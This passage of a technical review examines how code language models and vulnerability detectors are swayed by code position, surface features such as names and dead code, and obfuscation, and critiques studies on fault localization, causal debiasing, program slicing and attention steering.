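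The distance between the functions mattered for some models. Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B use sliding-window attention, in which each layer can use only a fixed number of preceding tokens, here 4,096. Information can in principle travel further by passing from layer to layer, but neither model could retrieve a string from a function much more than 4,000 tokens back. Distance barely affected GPT-4o.

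If masking is the problem, showing the model the text twice should help, since every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this with seven models on general questions, mathematics and two list-searching tasks. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and worsened none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 cases and hurt in one, perhaps because models often restate the question when they reason. None of these tests involved code, but they suggest that masking limits a model most when it has to answer without reasoning first.

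### Where the located faults lay

In the fault-localization study, Haroon and colleagues put faults at random places in each quarter of a file. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the lines and 6% were in the last. If each quarter held the same number of faults, models were about nine times as likely to find one in the first quarter as in the last. The researchers hypothesize that models lose context or attend less to code further down the file, but they did not measure attention.

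An uneven mix of fault types is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy was lowest in the last quarter for all four types. Miscounting lines is a more serious possibility. Suppose a model that has to give a line number has a 1.2% chance of losing count at each line, and never recovers. In a program of 250 lines, the average length in the study, about 55% of its correct answers would fall in the first quarter and 6% in the last, even if it recognized every fault equally well. A low rate of miscounting could therefore produce a large drop in accuracy, though this calculation doesn't show that the models miscounted.

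*Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) reports that models often named the wrong line even when every line was numbered, so its method has them mark the faulty line in a copy of the program instead. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), however, reports that models reviewed code better when they received line numbers.

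However, models also find faults near the top more often in experiments that don't use line numbers. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to copy out the vulnerable line. They moved each of 15 real vulnerabilities through files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters in steps of 500, filling the rest with other code from its original file or project. In the larger files, the models found the same vulnerability less often when it was near the end.

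When models blamed the wrong lines, those lines were spread fairly evenly through files of 4,000 and 8,000 characters but clustered near the start of files of 16,000 and 25,000 characters. A model that tends to blame early lines will find more of the early faults, even if it reads the whole file equally well. Sovrano and colleagues point out that most real vulnerabilities in their collection also lay in the first 10,000 characters, so models may have learned this tendency from training data. Position would then be a spurious feature. A simpler possibility is that models report the first suspicious line they find, and the filler code may have contained several.

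In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models to name faulty methods (functions that belong to a class) rather than lines. They gave the models a failing test, the resulting error and a list of the methods the test ran. GPT-4o-mini ranked the faulty method as the most suspicious for 57.4% of 501 Java faults when that method was first in the list, but for only 19.4% when the list was reversed. When they split the list into batches of up to 50 methods, the gap was about 22 percentage points with the original method names and 20 with new ones, so most of it probably doesn't come from the model remembering these well-known bugs.

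When the methods were listed in random order, GPT-4o-mini ranked the faulty method first for about 21% of the faults, hardly more than the 19.4% when the faulty method was listed last and far below the 57.4% when it was listed first. If accuracy declined steadily down the list, the result for random order should have been roughly halfway between those two figures. The models seem to have strongly preferred the first method rather than had increasing trouble with later ones, though shuffling also disturbed the order of the other methods.

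Rafi and colleagues report that the effect nearly disappeared when they gave GPT-4o-mini ten methods at a time and let it update its ranking after each batch. It then ranked the faulty method first for 43.3% of faults in the best order and 42.1% in the worst. But two opposite effects may be cancelling out. For the 157 faults with the shortest prompts, which contained only about six methods each, the gap between the two orders was 35 percentage points, or 55 faults, when the model was given the whole list at once. Most of those lists fit into a single batch, so batching should have changed that gap little. Yet the gap over all 501 faults with batching was only 6 faults. The model must therefore have done better on longer lists when the faulty method came last, perhaps because it read that method just before giving its final ranking.

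An experiment could separate these explanations by moving a faulty function to the top, middle and bottom of the same file, with helpers always above the functions that call them. Half the prompts would ask for the line number and half for the line itself. Testing the same layouts without the fault would show how often a model flags lines in each position when nothing is wrong. If the decline appears only when models give line numbers, they are miscounting. If they flag early lines just as often in the fault-free files, much of the early advantage comes from guessing. A decline that remains after both checks would be good evidence that models analyse later code less well.

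### Misplaced returns

Haroon and colleagues also write that seven of their ten models did best on misplaced return statements, which end a function too early. They attribute this to the way models process tokens in sequence. They argue that a return shifts a model's attention by changing which later tokens the model treats as reachable, but again they did not measure attention.

Their accuracy figures don't match the count of seven. Misplaced returns were the easiest fault for five of the ten models in Python and for three in Java. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 44.8% of them in Python, its best result there, but only 11.2% in Java, its worst. An effect that came simply from reading tokens in order should appear in both languages. (The ranking in Java is uncertain in any case. Every score there for off-by-one loops is a multiple of 1/24, so there were probably very few such faults.)

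Where misplaced returns were easier to find, two ordinary differences could explain it. A return in the middle of a block looks odd by itself, whereas `a - b` looks normal unless the reader knows that the program should add. The Java compiler even rejects a statement placed directly after an unconditional return. An early return also tends to do more damage because it can disable most of a function, which makes its effect easier to connect with the description of what the program should do.

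To test these explanations, researchers could compare return statements that look equally odd but do different amounts of damage, such as one that skips a function's main loop and one that skips only a final log message. They could also match each return with a swapped operator that makes the same number of tests fail. If returns were still easier to find after both checks, measuring attention and intervening on it would be worthwhile.

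### Copying code and working out what it does

A model may find code without being able to use it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025; ACL 2026) distinguishes lexical recall, the ability to reproduce code word for word, from semantic recall, the ability to work out what the code does when run. The researchers tested both abilities in ten models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B.

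Each prompt contained one of 800 short Python functions from CruxEval, placed at one of 11 evenly spaced positions among 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated functions, for a total of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. In the test of lexical recall, each line began with a unique key, and the model had to copy the function between two given keys. In the main test of semantic recall, the model had to predict the same function's output. The question appeared both before and after the code, and the model had to answer immediately.

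The six larger models copied functions with over 95% accuracy wherever the functions appeared in the program. Output prediction was less accurate when the function was away from the start or end of the program, and least accurate when it was 60% to 80% of the way through. The median model lost 53% of its accuracy between its best position and its worst. Researchers have often found the same weakness with ordinary text and call it "lost in the middle".

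Success at copying doesn't rule out a failure to find the right function in output prediction, because the copying test gave the model the exact keys to look for, whereas in output prediction it had to find the function by its name, `f`. Copying is also easier for a transformer because it can look back at the code for each token it writes. To predict an output immediately, it has to find the code and carry out the computation before writing anything.

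Štorek and colleagues suspected that familiar-looking functions let models guess the output and so hid some of the damage. To measure how much a task depends on the details of the code, they deleted lines from it and computed a sensitivity score:

sensitivity = average of (R(C) − R(C′)) / R(C),

where R(C) is a model's accuracy on the complete code C, and R(C′) is its accuracy on a version C′ with lines missing. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) An answer counted as correct if it matched the complete function's output. A high score means that accuracy falls quickly as lines disappear.

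When the researchers ran the incomplete functions in Python, removing one line lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. The models' accuracy at predicting outputs fell much more slowly, losing only 60% of its original level even with half the lines gone. The models can evidently guess what many incomplete functions were meant to return. But this doesn't show that they guess when the code is complete, since a programmer who can fill in a missing line may still read the line when it's there. Many of the incomplete functions would also have crashed, and for those the intended output was a sensible answer to a prompt that required a value.

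The researchers then built SemTrace, a task without such help. Each function fills a list with 4 to 10 values, using lines such as `arr[0] = x - 43` in random order and with random numbers. Without surrounding code, the larger models had a median accuracy of 86%, well above their 55% on CruxEval outputs. But their median loss from best to worst position was 93%. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B fell 53 percentage points, from about 58% to 5%.

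Part of the contrast with CruxEval comes from the scoring, since a SemTrace answer counts only if every value in the list is right. If the list has seven values and errors are independent, a fall in per-value accuracy from 93% to 65% lowers whole-list accuracy from about 58% to 5%. Štorek and colleagues also scored values separately and found the same pattern with a smoother decline. The weakness in the middle is therefore real, but the 93% figure exaggerates how much of the code the models failed to use.

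Some models also gave answers such as `81-43` instead of 38, particularly the Gemma and Llama models when the function was near the middle. They had found the right line and substituted the right input, but had not done the subtraction. GPT-4.1 got nearly every two-digit SemTrace answer right at every position. With numbers of four digits or more, its accuracy depended on position, falling by up to 31 percentage points with four-digit numbers. The researchers conclude that it had memorized two-digit arithmetic. Even with memorized arithmetic, it still had to read the right number from each line, so position may have harmed the calculation more than the reading.

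### An early advantage or a weak middle

The two patterns seem to conflict, because Haroon and colleagues found accuracy lowest in the last quarter of the file, while Štorek and colleagues found that it recovered there. Length alone doesn't explain the difference. The fault-localization programs averaged about 4,000 tokens, judging by the study's totals, and Štorek and colleagues already found weaker accuracy in the middle of prompts that long. The choice of models isn't an obvious explanation either, since both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, although Haroon and colleagues don't report how position affected each model.

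The tasks differ more. In output prediction, the prompt names the function, so a preference for blaming early code has no effect. In fault localization, the model has to choose among hundreds of lines, and both guessing and miscounting favour faults near the top. This explanation fits the tests of vulnerable lines and faulty methods, which also required a search and favoured early code. The measurements differ too, and results reported by quarter could hide a recovery in the last few lines.

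Theoretical work gives reasons to expect the beginning and end of a text to have a strong influence on a model. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), causal masking favours early tokens, and more so in deeper layers, because later tokens draw on states that already contain information from earlier ones. Some methods of encoding position favour nearby tokens instead. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include the residual stream in their analysis in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and find that these components together often give the most influence to the two ends of the text. Training and the task can strengthen or offset this architectural tendency.

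Position may matter little in short pieces of code. *SoK* (2025) found no significant relation between a vulnerability's position within a single function and a model's chance of detecting it. But in the test of faulty methods, position had a large effect even in the shortest lists, so keeping a prompt short may not remove the effect.

### Reordering real files

Reordering Java functions was no more harmful than other edits were on average. It left models with about 17% of their earlier successes, while a single edit of any kind to Java code left them with an average of 15.8%. This weakens Haroon and colleagues' interpretation of the 83% loss after reordering as a sign that physical location plays a prominent part in how models reason about code. The 83% figure also has the problems described earlier, because the researchers retested only successes and reordering can move the faulty line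 a long way.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found a much smaller effect when models worked as agents that could search files and run code. The agents had to fix 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source Python projects. The researchers shuffled the functions, classes and methods in the files that the correct fix changes, but kept any definition that Python needs while loading the file ahead of the code that uses it. They averaged the results over three shuffles.

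| Model | Issues fixed, original order (%) | Issues fixed, shuffled (%) | Increase in input tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 43.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 43.4 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 72.0 | 5.0 |

Only the loss for GPT-5.4-mini was statistically significant, at about 7% of that model's original successes. The figures are net changes, so some issues an agent newly fixed may offset others it no longer fixed. Renaming files, modules and functions throughout a project lowered the same models' success rates by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points.

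An agent can work around a bad order by searching for a function by name, opening only that part of the file and running the tests to check its fix. It also never has to report a line number. GPT-5.4-mini seems to have made up for some of the disruption by reading more, since its input grew by 62%. Order also made little difference when *Beyond More Context* (2025) reversed the order of the files supplied to models for code completion. Results improved by 3% in Python and did not measurably change in Kotlin.

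## Shortcuts learned by vulnerability and defect detectors

A bias toward early lines is one of the shortcuts that a model might learn from its training data. Vulnerability detectors are useful for studying how models learn such shortcuts, because researchers can count how often each feature occurs with each label in the training data. A typical detector is a small transformer that reads one function and outputs the probability that the function is vulnerable. Its developers train it on thousands of functions labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". Training strengthens the detector's reliance on any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to what makes the code vulnerable.

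Suppose the training functions come from two projects, and the one with more recorded security fixes happens to use the variable name `ctx` everywhere.

| | Functions | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Training projects, with `ctx` | 500 | 400 |
| Training projects, without `ctx` | 500 | 100 |
| New project, with `ctx` | 600 | 30 |
| New project, without `ctx` | 400 | 20 |

A detector that flags every function containing `ctx` is right on 800 of the 1,000 training functions. It would also be right on about 80% of unseen functions from the same two projects, so the usual test wouldn't expose the shortcut. In the new project, 5% of functions are vulnerable, whether or not they contain `ctx`. The detector raises 570 false alarms there and is right on only 410 of 1,000 functions.

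### Labels that a function alone can't settle

Most research on these detectors assumes that a function can be labelled from its own code alone. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading software-engineering and security venues and found that 88% defined the task this way. It then examined functions from the most popular datasets and found that more than 90% could not be labelled without knowing how the rest of the program used them. For example, one function divides by its parameter `num_splits` and crashes if that parameter is zero, but every caller might already rule that out.

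Detectors nevertheless score well on these datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without the order or structure of the code, and it performed about as well as leading detectors. They conclude that the detectors rely on spurious features.

That goes somewhat further than the evidence. The word counts show that a detector could reach such scores without analysing structure, but they don't show that the transformers do this. Some words are also relevant, since a call that copies memory is a reason to look for an overflow. Even when missing context makes a label uncertain, the code can still help predict it. For example, a function that divides by an unchecked parameter is more likely to be defective than one that checks the parameter first. To find out which features a trained detector uses, researchers have to change a feature and see whether the prediction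 changes.

### Names and calls that go with a label

Rahman and colleagues made such changes. As described earlier, random variable names had little effect on their detectors, but names typical of the opposite label had a larger one. To make the same comparison for calls to library functions, they inserted dead code containing calls typical of the opposite label and, as a control, random dead code. The table gives F1 scores on Devign, a roughly balanced dataset from two C projects, and Big-Vul, in which about 6% of functions are vulnerable.

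| Detector and dataset | Unedited | Random dead code | Calls typical of the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Devign | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| UniXcoder, Big-Vul | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Random dead code lowered the score by at most 0.02, while dead code correlated with the label lowered it by up to 0.29. This gap is much better evidence that the model relies on a spurious feature than a drop in accuracy after an arbitrary edit, which might only mean that the edited code was unlike the training data.

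The F1 scores themselves need some care. With precision P (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall R (the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags),

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A detector that flags every function has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of vulnerable functions in the data. Its F1 on Big-Vul would be about 0.11, so the detectors tested there did no better than this after the edit. On Devign, where about 46% of functions are vulnerable, its F1 would be 0.63. That is as good as any of the table's scores on unedited code, so accuracy is more informative on that dataset.

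### What training on edited code repairs

An obvious remedy is to train detectors on edited code. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tested this with six detectors, five of them from a public leaderboard. The detectors were among the best of their time, but none had more than 222 million parameters, and they matter now mainly as evidence about learning from labels.

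The researchers used eleven semantics-preserving edits. These rename the parameters or the function, reorder the parameters, move the body into a separate function, remove comments, or insert dead code, white space, a comment, a call to a new function that returns nothing, or a comment containing code from the training set. The eleventh picks one of the other ten at random for each function. For each edit, their first algorithm

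1. trains a detector on ordinary code and tests it on edited code,
2. trains another on code with the same edit and repeats the test, and
3. tests this second detector on code with each of the other edits.

It compares every result with the ordinary detector's score on unedited code, which averaged 0.657 accuracy on Devign and about 0.87 F1 on a second dataset, VulDeePecker.

| Training code | Change in accuracy, Devign | Change in F1, VulDeePecker |
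|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Same edit as the test code | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Different edit from the test code | −0.032 | −0.059 |

Training detectors on the same edit they were tested on recovered most of the lost performance, but training on a different edit recovered none. Risse and Böhme report that a different edit made the loss 30.2% worse on Devign and 77.5% worse on VulDeePecker. These figures average each detector's percentage change, which gives great weight to detectors that had lost almost nothing. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker, for instance, more than tripled, but only from 0.006 to 0.020. The average losses in the table grew by 28% on Devign and 37% on VulDeePecker, and two of the six detectors did slightly better on VulDeePecker after training on a different edit. Training on one edit therefore doesn't seem to protect a detector against another, but the evidence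 that it does harm is weaker.

Detectors regained part of the lost accuracy when the researchers trained them on a random mixture of edits that left out the one used in the test. But several of the edits are similar to each other, such as the different ways of adding comments, so this training may not help with an entirely new kind of edit.

Renaming lowered accuracy on Devign by about one percentage point or less, which agrees with the result for random names above. Copying training code into a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points, depending on the detector. Such a comment can add words that the detector has learned to associate with a label, but the researchers didn't test whether this caused the drop.

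Research on flaky tests has found a similar pattern. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and a classifier has to name the cause, such as a race between threads. In *NeuroFlake*, Hoque and Ahmed (2026) cite results in which an earlier classifier, FlakyLens, lost 18.37 F1 points after dead code was inserted and 10.98 after renaming. Their own classifier combines GraphCodeBERT with a list of words statistically associated with each cause and found in at least three projects. They never put tests from one project in both the training and the test data, which prevents the kind of shortcut that `ctx` offered.

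After training on code with renamed variables and dead code, the classifier lost 4.26 points from renaming and 6.61 from dead code. The second figure should be about 5.6, because a 3.05-point rise in the score for concurrency problems was averaged in as a fall. Without the list of words, the loss was 5.1, so the robustness seems to come from the training rather than from the list.

That training lowered the F1 score on unedited tests from 69.34 to 64.84. The dead code used in the evaluation was also very similar to that used in training, with a `while(false)` block in place of an `if(false)` block, so this was closer to training on the same edit than on a different one. Only 280 of the 8,574 tests in the dataset are flaky, too few for a difference of a point or two to mean much.

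### A vulnerable function and its patch

A patch often changes only one or two lines, so a vulnerable function and its patched version share nearly all their names, calls and formatting. A detector that relies on those features should classify both versions the same way. Risse and Böhme's second algorithm tests detectors on such pairs. After ordinary training on Devign, the six detectors averaged 43.4% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

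The researchers conclude that the detectors can't distinguish vulnerabilities from patches. That describes three of them, which scored between 50% and 53%. But a detector that overlooked every patch would score exactly 50%, and CodeBERT scored 29.4%, GraphCodeBERT 34.2% and UniXcoder 41.4%. If A is the accuracy on pairs, the share of pairs that a detector gets exactly backwards exceeds the share it gets entirely right by

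1 − 2A.

CodeBERT called the patched version vulnerable and the vulnerable one safe in at least 41% of pairs, so it must have responded to some difference between the two versions. Patches often add checks, and functions with many checks may have looked like the vulnerable ones in training. It may also have responded to a difference in formatting, because the researchers copied the vulnerable versions from the existing dataset but extracted the patched ones from the projects' histories themselves.

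Wrong labels can't explain these results. When the researchers checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they confirmed 68, rejected 23 and could not decide on 9. A perfect detector would therefore score about 84% to 89% on the pairs, but detectors trained on pairs reached 59.8%. They also did worse on the standard test than detectors with ordinary training.

CoTexT had the best F1 score on the pairs, 0.667, which is the score a detector gets by flagging every function in a balanced set. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) argues more generally that scores on paired benchmarks depend more on how often a model flags functions than on the model itself.

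Some detectors have input limits so short that they sometimes never receive the part of a function that the patch changed. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder accept at most 512 tokens. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, examined 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from another dataset, PrimeVul, and found that 27% of the pairs became identical when cut to this length. A detector trained on these pairs sees the same text with opposite labels and can learn nothing useful from it.

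### Averaging out the influence of names

Rahman and colleagues tried to remove the influence of spurious features with a method from causal statistics, which they call CausalVul. They assume that hidden factors, such as a programmer's experience or the type of software, affect both the names and calls in the code and the chance of a vulnerability. Names then predict the label without causing it. Let X be the code, Y the label and M the spurious features. An ordinary detector estimates P(Y | X = x), the probability of a vulnerability in code that looks like x. CausalVul aims instead for the probability if someone had set the code to x regardless of those hidden factors, written with the operator "do":

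P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₘ P(Y | X = x, M = m) P(M = m).

The method predicts a function's label with each possible set of spurious features, then averages the predictions, weighting each by how common its set is. Suppose a detector gives a function a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable when it is paired with names typical of vulnerable code, and 0.3 when it is paired with names typical of safe code. If both kinds of name are equally common, the adjusted probability is 0.6, whichever names the function actually has.

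In practice, the researchers represent the function by a vector r from the detector's last layer. They represent M by a vector from the fourth layer for a different function, the partner. During training, the partner has the same label as the function and similar names or calls, which encourages the classifier to attribute their effect to the partner's vector. For a prediction, the method draws 40 partners at random and averages:

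P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ (1/40) Σᵢ P(Y | r, mᵢ).

The weak point is that r still contains information about the function's own names. The averaging cancels only the influence the classifier has learned to assign to the partner. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure r has captured the real causes of vulnerabilities, so they rely on the measured results.

With the best way of choosing partners for each detector, F1 on unedited Devign code rose from 0.61 to 0.66 for CodeBERT, from 0.63 to 0.66 for GraphCodeBERT and from 0.64 to 0.68 for UniXcoder. Gains on Big-Vul were 0.02 to 0.03. On Devign code with misleading calls, UniXcoder improved from 0.35 to 0.57 and CodeBERT from 0.52 to 0.62. GraphCodeBERT improved from 0.47 to 0.52 with one way of choosing partners but fell to 0.35 and 0.39 with two others. On Big-Vul code with misleading calls, no detector scored above 0.14, so most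 of that problem remained.

The researchers also report improvements of up to 200% when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The largest was for UniXcoder, whose score rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when it was trained on Big-Vul and tested on Devign. A detector that guessed at random would show the same rise if it flagged 14% of the Devign functions instead of 4%. The adjustment may therefore have made the detector flag more functions without making it better at identifying vulnerable ones. When the detectors were trained on Devign and tested on Big-Vul, no score exceeded 0.13, which is about what flagging every function would achieve.

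### Conflicting results for the same detectors

Li and colleagues evaluated 18 models and took more care to avoid data leakage, testing on later code than they used for training. They also tested some of the better models on functions that had been restructured. Negating a condition and swapping its branches lowered performance by 15.8% on average, while splitting a compound condition into separate branches lowered it by only 1.3%. Replacing variable names, parameter names and text strings with placeholders lowered it by about 1%. UniXcoder's performance fell by an average of only 0.1% across the restructuring edits.

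The researchers credit UniXcoder's original training, which included a task that brings the vectors for different views of the same code closer together. But of the six detectors that Risse and Böhme tested on Devign, UniXcoder lost the most accuracy, and it also had the largest drop from misleading calls. Its original training evidently didn't make it robust in general. That training may help when an edit rearranges existing code but not when it adds new material.

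Formatting can also affect a detector's performance. PDBERT, the best of the small detectors, was trained on code with line breaks, and its performance fell by 6.9% when Li and colleagues removed the line breaks from the test code.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, tried to use this instability to improve accuracy. If a detector's answer varies between equivalent versions of a function, a vote over several versions might be more accurate than a single answer. They collected 39 published edits that should preserve meaning and checked up to 20 results of each by hand. They rejected 23 of the edits because they changed what the code meant. One moved the declaration of a loop variable into the first of two loops, which left the second using an undefined variable. No edit from NatGen, the tool Rahman and colleagues first used to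 edit their test code, passed the check. Such errors would rarely remove a memory leak, but they mean that a detector in these studies may have been given broken code rather than equivalent code.

Voting with the 16 remaining edits didn't improve accuracy. VulBERTa, one of the two detectors in the study, classified 64.71% of the original Devign functions correctly, and no combination of versions or detectors did better. Majority votes over the original and edited versions scored between 48% and 51%, below the score of about 54% that calling every function safe would have achieved.

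Hort and colleagues also report that the edits changed 49% of predictions, about as many as would change if the predictions before and after the edits were unrelated. Risse and Böhme had found average losses of only about two percentage points for the same two types of detector on the same dataset, and some of the edits came from Risse and Böhme's code. A net loss can be small even when many predictions change, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. But a rate of change at the level of chance suggests that the detectors received the edited functions in a form they couldn't handle. The 49% is therefore a doubtful measure of reliance on surface features.

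### Program slices as input

Another approach is to remove irrelevant code before the detector receives it. A backward slice starts from one point in a program and keeps only the statements that can affect it, either by supplying a value or by deciding whether it runs. Slicing also removes comments. Li and colleagues found that training and testing small detectors on slices improved their performance by 4% on average, partly because more of the relevant code then fits into 512 tokens.

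*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) uses two fine-tuned models of 32 billion parameters each. The first writes a query that searches a graph of the program's syntax, control flow and data dependencies for a suspicious path. A program-analysis tool runs the query and adds all the code that can affect that path, and the second model classifies the resulting slice. The slices were 68% to 91% shorter than the original code, and the researchers report that detection held up under edits that don't change what the code does.

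Slicing doesn't remove every shortcut. It keeps names, so a correlation like the one with `ctx` survives. It can also keep some dead code. In the edited `count_even`, the block that never runs assigns a value to `largest`, which the function returns, so a slicer that doesn't evaluate the condition `if False` would keep the block. The model that writes the query also reads the whole function, including its surface features, and can choose the wrong path. Security experts examined 25 cases that the system had misclassified, and in 40% of them the query looked for the wrong type of vulnerability.

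The results on new data are modest. On 259 vulnerable and 259 safe functions from SVEN, a dataset the models had not trained on, accuracy was 60% and F1 was 0.70. The system flagged about 85% of the functions, and flagging all of them would have given an F1 of 0.67. On 80 functions from PrimeVul, it flagged 18, all correctly, and missed 22 other vulnerable ones. Lekssays and colleagues set the flagging threshold separately for each dataset, using 20 labelled examples.

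### From small detectors to general models

The shortcuts in these experiments probably don't carry over to a general model that answers a prompt. CodeBERT associated certain names with vulnerability because of the labels in one dataset, and there is no reason to expect the same association in a model that wasn't trained on those labels. General models can also read far more than 512 tokens, which removes the problem of identical pairs, at least for single functions.

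Prompted models have other weaknesses on this task. When Li and colleagues prompted CodeLlama-13B without fine-tuning, it called every function vulnerable. GPT-4o Mini, the best prompted model in their main comparison, had a balanced accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 71.3% for the fine-tuned PDBERT and 50% for guessing. GPT-5 Mini, a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o Mini on more recent code but still worse than most of the fine-tuned models. The researchers didn't include GPT-5 Mini in their edit tests, so their results don't show how much it relied on surface features.

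Other models can acquire shortcuts the same way these detectors did. Fine-tuning on labelled functions favours whatever predicts the label, and a larger model can learn such correlations as easily as a small one. Size brought little benefit in this comparison, where a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder with about 33 billion parameters reached 70.5%, slightly below PDBERT with 125 million. A company that fine-tunes a current model on its own past vulnerabilities could therefore create a new version of the `ctx` problem, and would notice it only by testing on projects outside the training data.

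## What attention and internal states show

Comparing a model's answers before and after an edit can show that a surface feature affected them, but not how. When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for the cause in its attention and internal states. Most of the models studied this way are small by current standards, so the results are better evidence of how such failures arise than of how often they occur in the strongest models.

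### Attention after obfuscation

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, presented at the software-engineering conference ASE in October 2026, tests a method called CodeSteer that redirects a model's attention. The researchers first measured how much obfuscating code harms a model's predictions of its output. They used 164 Java programs from the HumanEval-X benchmark and 698 from CruxEval-X. Each question paired a program with a claim about its result, such as `s.vowelsCount("ACEDY") == 3`, and the model had to answer true or false. They obfuscated the programs by renaming identifiers, adding dead code, flattening the control flow, or routing calls through extra functions.

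All four models did worse on both benchmarks, by 5.7 to 12.5 percentage points. If true and false claims are equally common, guessing gives about 50%, so Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly half of its lead over guessing when it fell from 76.5% to 64.0% on HumanEval-X.

Most of that fall comes from an odd result in which renaming cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 40.2%. Dead code, flattening and extra calls each lowered it by between 3 and 6 points. Random guessing should score about 50%, so renaming must have done more than hide information. The model may have favoured one of the two answers, or written answers that the scoring script couldn't read. On CruxEval-X, renaming lowered the same model's accuracy by only 8.6 points, while dead code lowered it by 17.

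The researchers then recorded attention in the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B. For each attention head, they computed

code bias = attention to code tokens − attention to instruction tokens,

where each term is the sum of the head's weights on tokens of that kind. When the model answered correctly, many heads in its last four layers favoured code more strongly after obfuscation. When it answered incorrectly, this shift was largely absent.

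The researchers think obfuscation pushes the model from recognizing names towards working through statements, and some of its written explanations fit this. In their example, the model applied the textbook formula when it saw a function called `binomialCoefficient`, but traced the loop after obfuscation. The share of correct answers with a substantial explanation also rose from 65% to 71%.

The code-bias score is weaker evidence because it treats all code tokens alike. A head that concentrates on dead code or a misleading name gets the same score as one that concentrates on the loop. The score also depends on length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 200 code tokens and 100 instruction tokens, its code bias is 0.67 − 0.33, or about 0.33. If obfuscation doubles the code to 400 tokens, the score rises to 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, although the head is no more selective than before.

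The shift was largely absent from wrong answers, which length alone can't explain. But the wrong answers also came from a different mix of programs and were more often malformed. Tracing a program in writing also calls for more attention to the code, so the shift may be a by-product of tracing rather than the cause of the correct answer.

An attention weight determines how strongly a head draws on another token's vector, but not what that vector contains or what later layers do with it. Even a large weight has little effect if the vector contributes little after the head transforms it, or if a later layer cancels the contribution. By the middle layers, the vector at a word like `return` may also contain information about the loop above it, so a head that attends to `return` may be using information about the loop instead of the word. Nobody has tested the suggestion that misplaced returns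 shift a model's attention, and a map of attention weights alone would not be enough to support it.

### Redirecting attention with program slices

CodeSteer changes attention weights while a model writes its answer. It first uses program analysis to estimate which tokens matter:

1. It marks the inputs I, such as a function's parameters, and the outputs O, such as the value that a test checks.
2. It builds a graph that links two pieces of code when one supplies a value to the other, decides whether the other runs, or calls it.
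3. It keeps the pieces that depend on an input and can affect an output, written R⁺(I) ∩ R⁻(O), and adds the conditions that control them.
4. It gives the tokens in this slice weights p(k) that add up to one.

At each step of the answer, the method adjusts the attention a(k) that a head pays to token k:

a′(k) = a(k) (p(k) + ε)^β / Σⱼ a(j) (p(j) + ε)^β.

Here β sets the strength of the change, and the small constant ε keeps tokens outside the slice from losing all their attention. Suppose β is 1, ε is negligible, and a head gives 60% of its attention to a misleading comment, 20% to the line that updates a counter and 20% to everything else. If the values of p for these three are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the products are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.06. After rescaling, the comment gets 25% of the attention and the update gets 50%.

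CodeSteer makes this change only in late layers, in the quarter or so of heads that already attended most to the slice. It doesn't change how the model processes the prompt. As the answer gets longer, it can shift some of the weight to recently generated tokens.

The slice is only a rough guide to relevance. Like the slices used for vulnerability detection, it can keep dead code, and it can also leave out code that matters. In the edited version of `count_even`, the rule in step 3 would drop `largest = 0` because that line doesn't depend on the input, even though it affects the result. CodeSteer can partly compensate by giving every token in the function a small weight.

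The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the share of the loss that steering recovered.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Obfuscated | Obfuscated, steered | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval-X | 76.5 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CruxEval-X | 83.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, HumanEval-X | 77.7 | 68.3 | 74.9 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B, CruxEval-X | 79.0 | 66.9 | 70.3 | 28 |
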